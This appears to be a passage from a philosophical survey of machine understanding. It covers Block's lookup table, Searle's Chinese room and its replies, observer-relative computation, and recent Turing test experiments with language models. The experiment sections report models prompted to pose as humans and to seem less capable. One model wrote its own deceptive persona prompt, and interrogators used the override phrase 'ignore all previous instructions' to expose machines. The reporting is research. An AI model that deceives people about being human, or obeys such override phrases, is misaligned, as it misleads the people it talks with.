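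Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), agrees with Block that the machine is unintelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He compares it to a man who woos someone by reciting romantic poetry that a friend whispers to him, and so is not speaking for himself. On this view, Block's example supports a kind of behaviourism, and there could be "chaos inside" without it mattering to psychology.

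The comparison is apt, but someone who reads only the replies could not tell the machine's from Aunt Bertha's. Ben-Yami can call this a difference in behaviour only by counting where the words came from as part of it, and that is close to what Block wanted to establish. Block also considers a table created by a cosmic accident. Nobody wrote its lines, so it isn't reciting anyone's words, but it seems no more intelligent than the original. Block's explanation, that the table's processing is too simple, is the best one.

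### Why a language model is not a table

A language model is far too small to be a table of this kind. One with a trillion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, holds about 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> bits if each parameter takes 16 bits. Even if it used only one bit for each possible conversation, it could cover conversations of only about 44 characters, or nine words. Current models reply sensibly to new documents thousands of words long, so they must work out most of their replies by reusing the same parts in different combinations.

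A table could *describe* such a model. If the model always gives the same reply to the same text, and can take in only a limited amount of text, then someone could in principle list every input with its reply. But a list of sums could describe a pocket calculator in the same way, even though the calculator gets its answers by adding.

A language model isn't a lookup table, but it doesn't follow that it thinks. Psychologism rules out one kind of processing as unintelligent and leaves open which kinds are intelligent. Block thought that intelligence needed a certain "richness" of processing, perhaps involving general principles of learning and problem solving, but admitted that he couldn't say much more. He also pointed out that a machine might combine a fairly small table with a bag of tricks. A language model could similarly have memorised some of its answers and worked out others, so a good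 answer to a familiar question is weak evidence of reasoning.

In 1981 Block went further and suggested that a computer might not be thinking even if it simulated your psychology in full detail and replied just as you would. It would only be using a description of your thoughts to work out what you would say. Shieber reports that Block later said this went too far. If such a computer doesn't think, it can't be because it merely looks up its replies or because its processing is simpler than yours.

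## Searle, 1980 to 1992: the Chinese room, and whether computation needs an observer

A year before Block raised his doubt about simulated minds, John Searle had gone further, using a story about a man in a room to argue that no computer understands anything just because it runs a program. In 1990 he added a separate argument, that something is a computer only to someone who uses or interprets it as one.

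### The man with the rulebook

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, took his example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, whose programs answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Because a program of this kind had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants, it could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't state this.

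Searle imagines doing the program's work himself. He knows no Chinese, and he is locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols by their shapes and which ones to hand back. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he doesn't know what they mean. He also gets questions in English, which he answers because he understands them. He concludes that a computer running the program would have nothing that he lacks, so it wouldn't understand Chinese either.

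Others before Searle had imagined someone carrying out a program without knowing what it was for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions a chess program that Turing wrote for a person to work through on paper. The person did not need to know how to play chess. It also describes a Russian story of 1961 in which 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass numbers to each other for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese.

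Searle's target was what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands, and that the program also explains how people understand. He did not object to weak AI, which treats computers as useful tools for studying the mind. He said that people are machines that can think, and in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?* (1990) he called it an open question whether anything other than a living brain could. He admitted he had not shown that people understand English without running a program, only that nobody had given a reason to believe they run one.

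### From symbols to meanings

In the 1990 article, Searle set out the argument formally. Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for handling them, and semantics is what they mean.

1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds have contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not the same as semantics and is not enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves are not minds and are not enough to produce them.

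The room supports step 3, because the man has all the syntax and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. Searle also argued for that step more directly. If the man got bored, he could decide that the symbols stood for chess moves. A woman looking in at the window might read them as stock market predictions. Nothing in the symbols favours one reading over another.

That is easy to accept for a few marks on paper but harder for a complete set of rules. To read the rules as chess, the woman would have to interpret every possible exchange of Chinese questions and answers as sensible play, which may be impossible. But Searle doesn't need the chess reading to work. Even if only one reading fitted, someone might still say that the symbols merely have the same pattern as a conversation about hamburgers.

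Critics have focused on the words "by itself". A program printed in a book does nothing, but strong AI is a claim about running programs, which are physical processes. *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a parody by David Chalmers: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Searle answers that believers in strong AI can't appeal to the physics of the machine, since they say the physics is irrelevant. But they say only that it doesn't matter what the parts are made of. They do require the parts to affect one another as the program specifies. So step 1 is true of a written program, but it doesn't tell us everything about a machine that runs one. Searle could fairly add that a cake also needs flour, and that nobody has shown a mind doesn't need particular ingredients too.

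### The systems reply

The most common reply to Searle is that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. The system also includes the rulebook, the stores of symbols and the man's scratch paper.

Searle thought it absurd that a man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese when the man alone didn't. His main answer was to have the man memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. Everything in the system is now in the man, and he still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that the system doesn't either.

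In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, gave an answer that many others have since developed. He called the man Mr Hyde and the process in the man's head Dr Jekyll. Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but Jekyll may, if the process meets the other conditions for understanding. The man's head would then contain two minds. In a 1990 letter to *Scientific American*, McCarthy added that a man who had memorised the rules would be running an interpreter, as computers do all the time. An interpreter is a program that carries out another program's instructions. It may contain no information about chess and still run a program that plays chess well.

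*The Chinese Room Argument* recounts an example from the philosopher David Cole that makes the second mind easier to imagine. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers will not give Searle's height or breakfast. If the rules also cover Korean, the answers in Korean may express different memories and include a denial of knowing any Chinese. Two people would then seem to be answering, and neither would be Searle.

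Searle's inference is invalid as it stands, because a process inside a man might be able to do something the man can't. In Jack Copeland's example, part of a fielder's brain may solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, although the fielder couldn't solve them himself.

Searle objects that the only reason to believe in a second mind is that the answers are good, and whether good answers show understanding is what's in dispute. He says the part of him that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, whereas the part that handles Chinese knows only that "squoggle squoggle" comes after "squiggle squiggle". He also thinks the systems reply would give minds to too many things, including his stomach, which someone could describe as processing information because it takes in food, transforms it and passes it on.

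The comparison with the stomach is weak, because nobody has found a way to interpret digestion as a series of sensible answers to unexpected questions. Searle's account of the Chinese part of him also describes what *he* knows about Chinese. But he is right that McCarthy and Cole have only described a possibility. That is a bigger problem for Searle than for them, because he claimed to have refuted strong AI, and they can block the refutation just by showing that the man's ignorance is compatible with understanding somewhere else.

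### What the man's ignorance can tell us

The man in the room differs from the usual inner agent, such as a viewer in the head, who explains nothing about sight because he can already see. The man doesn't understand Chinese, though the room seems to, and Searle takes this as evidence that the room doesn't understand it either. But homuncular functionalism requires the parts to have less ability than the whole. If the man knew Chinese and answered the questions himself, the room would be like the chess automaton with a player hidden inside, and it wouldn't explain how anything understands. A man who doesn't know Chinese is the sort of part that a successful explanation ought to have, so his ignorance is poor evidence about whether the whole room understands.

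Memorising the rules was meant to avoid this difficulty, because the man is then no longer part of anything larger. But the argument then relies on the man being able to tell everything that goes on in him by reflecting on what he understands, and people can't do this for most of what their brains do. Some critics suggest that the man would understand Chinese without being aware of it. That is harder to believe than a second mind, since he couldn't say in English what a single symbol meant.

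The man in the room understands English, so he can read a rule and then obey it. *The Chinese Room Argument* points out that nothing in a computer reads the rules. Changes in voltage cause other changes in voltage. Searle replaced the computer's switches with a person and then asked him whether he understood Chinese. If we put the switches back, there is no one to ask, and we need another way to judge whether the machine understands. Searle could reply that if a man, who already has a mind, gains no understanding of Chinese from running the program, a set of switches won't either. That is probably true, but proponents of the systems reply never claimed that the switches would.

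The story also makes the task look far smaller than it would be. Suppose a language model has a trillion parameters and produces each word by using every parameter in one multiplication and one addition. A person doing one of these operations every second would take more than 60,000 years per word. Dennett thinks anything so slow would not be intelligent, because it couldn't respond to its surroundings in time. Block's example of very slow creatures suggests that it might still understand things. Either way, the size of the task is a good reason to distrust our intuition about a man with a book and a few baskets of symbols.

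### The robot reply and symbol grounding

The robot reply is that a computer could learn the meanings of words if it had a body, with cameras to see and arms to pick things up. Most people learn what a hamburger is in a similar way, by seeing or eating one, or by hearing about them from people who have.

Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from its camera, and some of those he hands out move its legs, but nobody has told him this. "I am the robot's homunculus," he writes, except that, unlike the traditional one, he doesn't know what is going on. He is still matching shapes, and the camera only gives him more of them to match.

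This answer has the same weakness as before, because the man's ignorance need not be the robot's. If the robot wrecked a city while Searle sat inside following his rules, nobody would say that Searle had meant to do it. *The Chinese Room Argument* reports another objection, which Jerry Fodor made in 1980. On many theories of meaning, a symbol is about something because it has the right causal connection to it. A photograph of Turing is of Turing because he was in front of the camera, even if someone mistakes it for a picture of another man. Fodor said Searle had shown only that a little man in the head is the wrong kind of connection between a robot's symbols and the world. Other kinds might work, but he admitted that nobody knew which.

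In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) tried to say what the connection should be. He compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads to more words to look up, and the learner never finds out what any of them means. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could have a meaning of their own, instead of one that depends on the people who read them.

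Harnad proposes stopping the regress with representations that are not symbols. Some are "iconic", and resemble the patterns that objects produce on the senses. Others are "categorical", and pick out the features that distinguish one kind of thing from another, such as horses from cows. A neural network could learn to detect these features from examples. The system then attaches names to the categories and combines the names to describe new ones. If "horse" and "stripes" are grounded, the system can learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and then recognise the first zebra it sees.

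Searle's answer to the robot reply is harder to repeat against Harnad's design, because handling symbols is only part of what that design does. A man who receives numbers from a camera and follows rules is not doing the sensory part. He might simulate it on paper, but Searle himself insists that simulating something is not the same as doing it.

Anyone who makes the robot reply concedes, as Searle noticed, that a program is not enough by itself. If Harnad is right, strong AI as Searle defined it is false, but a robot with a computer for a brain might still know what a hamburger is. Most people would care more about that than about strong AI. Harnad later argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the *feeling* of understanding. This makes the objection one about consciousness and leaves open whether the robot's words could be about hamburgers without that feeling.

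### Water pipes and artificial neurons

Another reply replaces the program's scripts and rules about restaurants with a simulation of every neuron in the brain of a Chinese speaker who is reading a story and answering questions about it. According to this reply, if the speaker understands the story, the computer must too.

Searle finds this an odd thing for a believer in strong AI to say, because the theory's appeal was that we could understand the mind without studying the brain. He then replaces the neurons with water pipes. The man looks up which valves to turn, each pipe connection matches a connection between neurons, and Chinese answers come out at the far end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything, and that the simulation copies the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to produce understanding.

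By this point, the man hardly matters, because he only turns valves. The argument rests on our feeling that plumbing can't understand. The visitor to Leibniz's mill had the same feeling, and it is no more reliable here.

Paul and Patricia Churchland made this complaint in 1990 with a comparison. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light can't consist of electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they oscillate far too slowly to be visible. Searle replied that light has a causal explanation in physics, whereas formal symbols have no causal powers apart from producing the next step when the program runs. This exception is larger than he allows, because those steps can steer a robot or hold a conversation. The question is whether they can also amount to understanding.

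*The Chinese Room Argument* describes a harder case for Searle. Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons one at a time. Surgeons replace each one with an artificial neuron, which Searle controls by radio from his room, turning switches according to a program. Every replacement affects its neighbours just as the original did, so Otto goes on talking as he always has. If Searle is right that only certain physical processes produce understanding, Otto may at some point stop understanding his own words while still saying, sincerely as far as anyone can tell, that he understands them. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn had described this outcome in 1980 to show how strange it was. Searle could accept it, since nothing in the case proves it impossible, but he would then have to say that a man could lose all understanding without anyone, including the man, being able to report the loss.

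### How anyone knows that others understand

The other minds reply is close to Turing's answer to Jefferson. We know only from their behavior that other people understand Chinese, so if a computer behaves the same way, we should say it understands Chinese too.

Searle answered this briefly. He said his question was what we attribute to others when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He argued that it can't be running a program, because the man in the room does that without understanding. This is a proper reply to anyone who defines understanding as good behaviour, but it doesn't help anyone tell whether a particular machine understands, and it assumes that the Chinese room argument works.

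Searle also considered a robot with a simulated brain that behaved just like a person. He agreed that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to believe that the robot had a mind, but said we would lose our reason to believe this once we learned that a program explained everything it did. But a complete account of a person's neurons would also explain everything that person does, and we would not stop believing that the person had a mind. Searle treats the two cases differently because he already holds that neurons, unlike programs, produce minds.

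### Searle's biological view

Searle thought understanding was a biological process, like digestion. He argued that brains cause minds, so anything else that had a mind would need causal powers at least equal to those of a brain. He gives thirst as an example in the 1990 article. The hormone angiotensin II acts on cells in the hypothalamus, part of the lower brain, and their firing makes us thirsty. Searle held that a computer could simulate every connection in this process without being thirsty, just as it could simulate a stomach without digesting anything.

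Searle's view allows for minds in things not made of flesh. He thought Martians might have minds although their brains were made of something else, and he compared the question to whether photosynthesis could work without chlorophyll. When others said that engineers might one day build machines with whatever causal powers minds need, he agreed. His only objection was that this was no longer strong AI, because it gave up the claim that the right program is enough for a mind.

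Searle's view is weak because he never says which of the brain's powers matter. A brain has a certain weight and temperature, and nobody thinks a machine must share those. Functionalists think the power that matters is the power to organise information and control behaviour, which a computer could have. The comparison with digestion doesn't settle whether Searle or the functionalists are right. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a computer that simulates an abacus really does calculate sums. We would need to know whether understanding is more like rain or arithmetic, and Searle assumes in his examples that it is like rain.

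Searle also accused believers in strong AI of a hidden dualism, since they treat the mind as something separate from the brain. This is unfair, because they can hold that a mind doesn't require a particular material without holding that it exists apart from matter. In the same way, a key opens a lock because of its shape, and a key of the same shape in another metal would open it too, but nobody concludes from this that shapes exist apart from metal.

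### Why a computer might need a user

In his 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle said he had conceded too much in the Chinese room argument by assuming that a computer has syntax and lacks only semantics. He now argued that a computer has no syntax of its own either.

1. To compute is to handle symbols, such as 0s and 1s, according to rules.
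2. Being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. A voltage is a 0 only because someone treats it as one.
3. So nothing is a computer because of its physics alone. It is one only relative to someone who uses or interprets it that way.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain is a computer, though anyone may choose to describe it as one.

Philosophers call a property observer-relative if it depends on how people use or regard a thing. Searle says that a rock shaped exactly like a chair would not function as a chair until somebody used it as one. Pumping blood is not observer-relative, because a heart does it whatever anyone thinks.

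Searle accused theories that treat the brain as a computer of relying on a homunculus. An ordinary computer has an owner who interprets what it does, but the brain does not. His main example was David Marr's theory of vision, which begins with the flat image on the retina and ends with a description of solid objects in space. Searle asked who reads the description. He added that we might as well say that a nail computes how far to go into a board from the force of the hammer and the hardness of the wood.

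Marr has a better answer than the comparison with a nail suggests, because a description needs a reader only if nothing else uses it. Cells can steer someone towards an open door without anyone looking at the cells. Marr's word "description" is misleading in the same way as "knowledge" in Young's account of the brain, but his theory doesn't depend on the word.

Searle also argued that dividing a homunculus into stupider ones doesn't get rid of it. He imagines a computer that multiplies six by eight. The cleverest homunculus knows how to multiply. The one below it can only add, so it adds six to itself seven times. Lower down, others convert ordinary numerals to binary, and at the bottom are many that only write a zero or erase a one. Dennett would say that switches can do this last job, so no homunculus is left. Searle replies that somebody outside the system still has to count a switch's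 voltage as a zero or a one. In his view, if multiplication exists only for an observer, as many of his opponents admit, then so do the zeros and ones.

Searle is right that the numbers depend on how we label the voltages. The circuit that picks the largest of eight numbers picks the smallest if we swap the labels. But Dennett wanted to explain how a thing without intelligent parts could do something that seems to need intelligence, and the switches explain that. Searle more or less admits this when he says that Dennett's method answers "a different question". The user he has found at the lowest level only tells us what the machine's results stand for and doesn't help it work.

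### Whether a wall can run a word processor

Searle illustrated his point by claiming that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word-processing program. He reasoned that a wall has so many moving molecules that some pattern in their movements must match the program's structure. Hilary Putnam had similarly argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. If they were right, it would be useless to say that the brain computes, because a rock would compute the same things.

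David Chalmers replied in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* that there are objective conditions for carrying out a computation. The system's parts must affect one another in the way that the program's states lead to one another. Chalmers (1996) applied this to Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, stressing that the match must hold for every state and input in the program's table, including those that never come up.

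Suppose someone put two nickels into Block's Coke machine this morning. We can make a wall match what the machine did by watching it for a few seconds and calling its condition at one moment "state 1" and at the next "state 2". But under the machine's table, a dime would have produced a Coke at once. Nothing we could have done to the wall counts as putting in a dime, and we have no reason to expect that doing it would have had the right effect. A program with twenty independent on-off switches has about a million states, and the wall would have to match the table for all of them.

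Searle expected this reply. He thought a stricter definition of computation could probably keep walls from counting as running WordStar, but he said it would not help, because computation would still depend on an outside interpretation. He seems to be wrong about this, since a system can meet Chalmers's conditions whether or not anyone notices. Searle has a stronger argument if he says that the conditions fix only a pattern of causes and leave open what the states mean.

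Bishop (2002) also criticizes Chalmers's account in *Counterfactuals cannot count*. He defends a weaker version of Putnam's result, that over a limited time any such system goes through the same series of states as a given program running on a given input. He argues that if experience came from running the program, it could hardly depend on steps the machine never took. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the right computation is enough for consciousness, but much less of one for understanding. When we say that someone understands multiplication, part of what we mean is that they would also have given the right answer to a different sum.

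Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, raises the problem that one system can carry out several computations at once. Suppose a device outputs more than 5 volts when both its inputs are above 5, less than 2.5 volts when both are below 2.5, and something in between otherwise. If we count everything above 5 volts as 1 and the rest as 0, it is an AND gate. If we count everything above 2.5 volts as 1, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 when at least one input is 1. Both descriptions are true independently of any observer. But if having a mind were a matter of carrying out the right computation, one brain might have two minds, and Chalmers would need a reason to prefer one of them.

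The philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini offers such a reason in his mechanistic account of computation. On this account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to turn some states into others according to a rule that depends only on certain differences between the states. The machine's own parts determine which voltages count as the same, so no observer has to decide. If the next gate responds one way to anything above 5 volts and another way to anything below, the boundary between the two states is at 5 volts. Walls don't count as computers, because they don't have the function of computing anything. Searle can't easily object to functions, since he says himself that hearts pump blood whatever anyone thinks.

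Piccinini's account needs no interpreter because a mechanism can compute, in his sense, without its states being about anything. His reply therefore defeats Searle's claim that only a user could make the brain a computer, but it does not address Searle's earlier claim that computing is not enough for understanding.

In *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, Preston tries to save part of Searle's argument. He points out that a chair nobody has ever sat on is still a chair, so whether a thing is a computer can't depend on whether someone is observing or using it. Birds flew in V-shaped groups before there were people to see them, so a shape can be a fact of nature. But he thinks somebody must once have assigned 0 and 1 to the states of a digital computer, and that it made no difference which state got which number. He compares this to money. It is an objective fact that a banknote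 is worth five pounds, but only because people with the authority to do so gave it that value. He concludes that if scientists say a brain computes, they are extending the word to something new.

Searle may be right that the word "computation" applies only relative to an observer, but the science doesn't depend on the word. A theory of vision has to describe which patterns of brain activity lead to which others, and how they guide what people do. If it gets these right, it makes little difference whether we call the process computing or only say it resembles what our machines do.

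### A rulebook that can do sums

The rulebook has had much less attention than the man who reads it. Choi (2026) argues in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* that the rulebook must contain a method for working out answers, because a finite book can't list them all. People can ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers, such as 7,823 and 4,567, and there are infinitely many such questions.

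Strictly, this proves only that a finite book can't answer every possible sum. A real conversation ends, so a finite list could in principle cover it. But there are about 10<sup>40</sup> sums of two twenty-digit numbers alone, so Choi's conclusion that the room can't be a look-up table machine of Block's kind holds for any book that could exist.

Choi uses this to distinguish memorising from knowing. His measure is the logarithm of the number of independent answers a system can give, divided by the length of its full description. A table of the hundred products of single digits takes about 700 bits and scores about 0.01, and larger tables score less. A method for multiplying stays the same length as the numbers get longer, so its score rises without limit. Choi says that a system with such a method *knows* multiplication, and he places the knowledge in the rulebook. This is odd because a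 book can't answer questions by itself, but he adds that something has to carry out the computation.

Searle could accept nearly all of this. He never said that his rules were a list of answers, and the man who memorises them does calculations in his head. He claimed that someone can carry out the right computation and still not know what the symbols mean. Choi replies that, wherever we can specify which answers are correct, meaning *is* choosing the right operations and putting them in the right order, so syntax is enough for semantics in those cases. He leaves conscious experience out of his definition and postpones the question of where intentionality comes from. Step 3 of Searle's argument is false under this definition, but Searle meant something else by "meaning". He wanted to know what makes a symbol about one thing rather than another, and we can't learn that from a correct answer.

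Arithmetic is nevertheless a bad example for Searle, who says the man has no way to learn what any of the symbols mean. A man who spent years applying the rules for addition might notice that ten of the shapes always come in the same order, and that going past the last of them changes the shape to the left. He could work out that they were numerals, as a visitor inside Pascal's calculating machine could work out that it adds. The rules for talking about restaurants would give him far fewer clues, and he might never discover which symbol meant a hamburger unless someone showed him one.

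## The imitation game played with real machines, 1966 to 2026

Searle's rulebook was imaginary, but a program already existed that held conversations by matching the forms of words. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. The program looks for keywords in what the user types, splits the sentence around them by one rule, and builds a reply from the pieces by another (Weizenbaum, 1966). If someone types "It seems that you hate me", ELIZA finds "you" and "me" and puts the word between them into a stored frame to reply "What makes you think I hate you?" It would do the same with a made-up verb in place of "hate".

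ELIZA's best-known rules imitate a psychotherapist, a clever choice because a therapist can ask about anything without seeming ignorant. A patient who mentions a boat trip won't be puzzled if the therapist says "Tell me about boats." A later program, Eugene Goostman, similarly posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language, so judges could put its odd replies down to his age or his English.

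In June 2014 the University of Reading announced in *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* that Eugene Goostman was the first program to pass the Turing test. It had convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human in five-minute chats. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) gives the pass mark as more than 30 per cent, so the program would have failed with one fewer judge. It had scored 29 per cent in 2012, according to *Eugene Goostman has done it again!*. Imperial College London's *DoC Professor disputes whether computer 'Eugene Goostman' passed Turing Test* reports that AI experts rejected the claim. They were right to, because the 30 per cent came from a forecast that Turing never offered as a pass mark, and two-thirds of the judges had recognised the machine.

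### Jones and Bergen's three experiments

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) provided the first strong evidence that a machine can win the three-player game. Jones and Bergen released early results in 2025, and the final version covers 489 people: 126 students in the first experiment, then 158 and 205 paid participants from a recruitment website in the second and third. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not adjust them to fit the results.

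In the first two experiments, the interrogator exchanged messages for five minutes with another participant and a machine, side by side on one screen, and then had to say which was the person. Someone who guessed at random would mistake the machine for the person half the time. Jones and Bergen instructed every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also told it to play a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine.

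The table shows the percentage of games in which the interrogator took the machine for the person.

| Machine | Students | Paid participants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

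With a persona, GPT-4.5 beat real people nearly three times in four. Without one, neither it nor GPT-4o did significantly better than ELIZA.

LLaMA's 56 per cent is weaker evidence than GPT-4.5's 73, because interrogators who weren't paying attention would have pulled any score towards 50. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, criticised the experiment's design because nearly a quarter of the interrogators who met ELIZA took it for the person and nobody earned a bonus for being right. They also objected that the same people served as interrogators in some rounds and witnesses in others, which might have confused them. But random guessing would not be expected to produce a score of 73 per cent, so inattention doesn't explain GPT-4.5's result.

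Five minutes is also short, and the median conversation had only eight messages. In the third experiment every game lasted 15 minutes, and the median rose to 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so Jones and Bergen gave the persona to GPT-5. Interrogators judged GPT-5 to be the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMA in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. LLaMA and ELIZA each scored about ten points lower than they had with the paid participants in the second experiment, so the extra time may have helped interrogators a little, but not enough for them to identify either language model reliably.

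### What the interrogators asked

Turing's sample questions were about a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In 61 per cent of the five-minute games, the interrogators made small talk instead, asking about things like the witness's job or day. In half of the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. They tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent.

Interrogators were right most often when they said something bizarre, such as a string of nonsense words, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". Few tried these tactics, and Jones and Bergen could not tell whether the tactics themselves helped or whether more skilful interrogators happened to use them. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. This makes sense because a model's training text is full of people describing such things.

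Interrogators most often based their verdicts on how the witness wrote, such as a typo or a casual phrase, and on how smoothly the conversation went. Some judged ELIZA human because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude or sarcastic. Ignorance was one of the better clues, and interrogators who judged a witness human because it didn't know something any AI should know were usually right.

### A Finnish game with 36 judges

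In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) report a test of ChatGPT 5.2 that they ran in May. They expected a language model to do worse in Finnish, because models have far less Finnish than English to learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. Each judge typed a question, saw one answer from another participant and one from the model, and chose between them. After at least three questions, the judge gave a final verdict. There was no time limit, and games took 30 to 100 minutes.

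The researchers asked the model to write a suitable prompt instead of inventing a persona themselves. The model wrote instructions to seem like an ordinary person rather than an intelligent or helpful one and to avoid understanding everything too quickly, with permission to forget details.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had registered that the model would pass if the judges' accuracy did not differ significantly from chance, so it passed. But 33 decided verdicts are too few to show that the judges were guessing. The 95 per cent confidence interval for their true accuracy runs from about 35 to 68 per cent. If their true accuracy were 65 per cent, an experiment this small would detect a difference from chance only about one time in three.

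The choices judges made after each question are better evidence because there were 178 of them, of which 66 were right, 70 wrong and 42 undecided. They are not independent, since each judge made several, but they make it unlikely that judges did more than slightly better than chance. The results clearly rule out the possibility that Finns could spot the model nearly every time.

The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer and instructed it to match that length, which may have kept the length of its answers from revealing that it was a machine.

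The judges' worst mistake was to treat colloquial Finnish as a sign that a person had written the answer. They gave this reason for 23 of their choices, of which 2 were right, 15 wrong and 6 undecided. In most of these cases the model had written the colloquial answer, so the judges had noticed a real difference but misinterpreted it.

### Why other experiments caught the machine

Sharon Temtsin, David Kaber, Diane Proudfoot and Christoph Bartneck got a very different result in 2025. They closely followed Turing's instructions for three players and set no time limit. All but one of their participants identified the machine, GPT-4 Turbo. Rahimov and colleagues give the success rate as 97 per cent.

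Rahimov and colleagues attribute this to the longer conversations. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 held up for 15 minutes and ChatGPT 5.2 for at least half an hour. The model and the prompt probably matter more. GPT-4 Turbo is older than any of the models that won, and the persona alone doubled GPT-4.5's score. In an earlier experiment by Jones and Bergen, GPT-4 with a persona passed as human 54 per cent of the time, though each interrogator talked to only one witness and so couldn't compare it with a real person. Nobody has given GPT-4 Turbo the winning persona in a three-player game, so we can't say how much of the difference is due to the model and how much to the prompt.

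The design of an experiment can also affect its results. Rahimov and colleagues used the same small model, Llama 3.2 1B, in two versions of the game. In the simple version, people talked to the model for two minutes and said whether it was human. In the stricter version, they had five minutes to compare it with a real person. They also took a short quiz on the instructions, kept to one role, and shared a bonus with the other person if they chose correctly. The stricter game raised the proportion of correct verdicts from 44 to 71 per cent when the model had instructions to imitate a person, and from 68 to 93 per cent when it did not.

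These are large improvements, but each group had only 29 to 41 people. The researchers also changed several things at once, so the improvement may not come from any one of them. The simple version had no human witnesses, so a participant who called everyone human would have scored zero there and about half in the stricter game without being any better at telling people from machines.

### Differences that people miss

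A perfect imitation should score about 50 per cent, so GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent means it was not strictly indistinguishable from a person. If the interrogators had reversed all their verdicts, they would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Jones and Bergen explain that interrogators compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave, and a machine may fit their idea of a person better than a real person does. The human witnesses, unlike GPT-4.5, had no instructions to use slang.

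In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) investigated whether people in such tests fail to tell humans from machines because there is no difference or because they miss one that exists. They gave people and GPT models short stories about lies, irony and misunderstandings, and collected correct written explanations of what the characters were thinking. Each of 3,824 judges then saw one human and one machine answer to the same question and tried to tell them apart.

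The researchers also trained a simple statistical model on features such as length, punctuation and typos. It distinguished human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent. Human judges did better than chance against both, but much worse against GPT-5. They still relied on length, which had helped identify GPT-4's answers but no longer helped with GPT-5's. They made little use of punctuation and typos, which did distinguish GPT-5's answers from human ones. GPT-5 was considerably better than people at identifying answers from its own generation of models.

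So people can struggle to spot a machine even when its writing is quite different from theirs. This doesn't show that software would detect GPT-5 as easily in the imitation game. The judges saw single answers and could not ask questions, and the models' answers were not written to pass as human. Prompting a model to make typos would remove one of the best clues.

Speech gives judges more clues, so machines still benefit from Turing's rule that players type. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges correctly classified 73 per cent of spoken dialogues, while nine AI models given the same task averaged 45 per cent.

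### What a win shows

GPT-4.5 passed by Turing's standard, which is that a machine should fool interrogators as often as a man posing as a woman does. Jones and Bergen did not run the game with a man and a woman for comparison, but a man competing against a real woman would be unlikely to win more than half the time, and GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games. Giving it a persona wasn't cheating, since Turing expected the machine to make deliberate mistakes. Turing did not require expert interrogators or longer games, though critics can reasonably ask for them.

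A win is not necessarily good evidence of thinking. Turing's game was demanding because interrogators could ask about anything. An interrogator who asks about someone's day uses little of that freedom, and stored replies work best in small talk. Changing the subject often would be a better test by Descartes's standard, since he thought no machine could reply sensibly to everything said to it.

The scores suggest that the game measures likeness to people more than intelligence. GPT-4o can write programs and explain a poem, whereas ELIZA rearranges the user's words, yet GPT-4o scored 21 per cent and ELIZA 23. GPT-4.5's score doubled when it received a persona, although it could reason no better than before. The Finnish prompt even tells the model not to try to appear intelligent.

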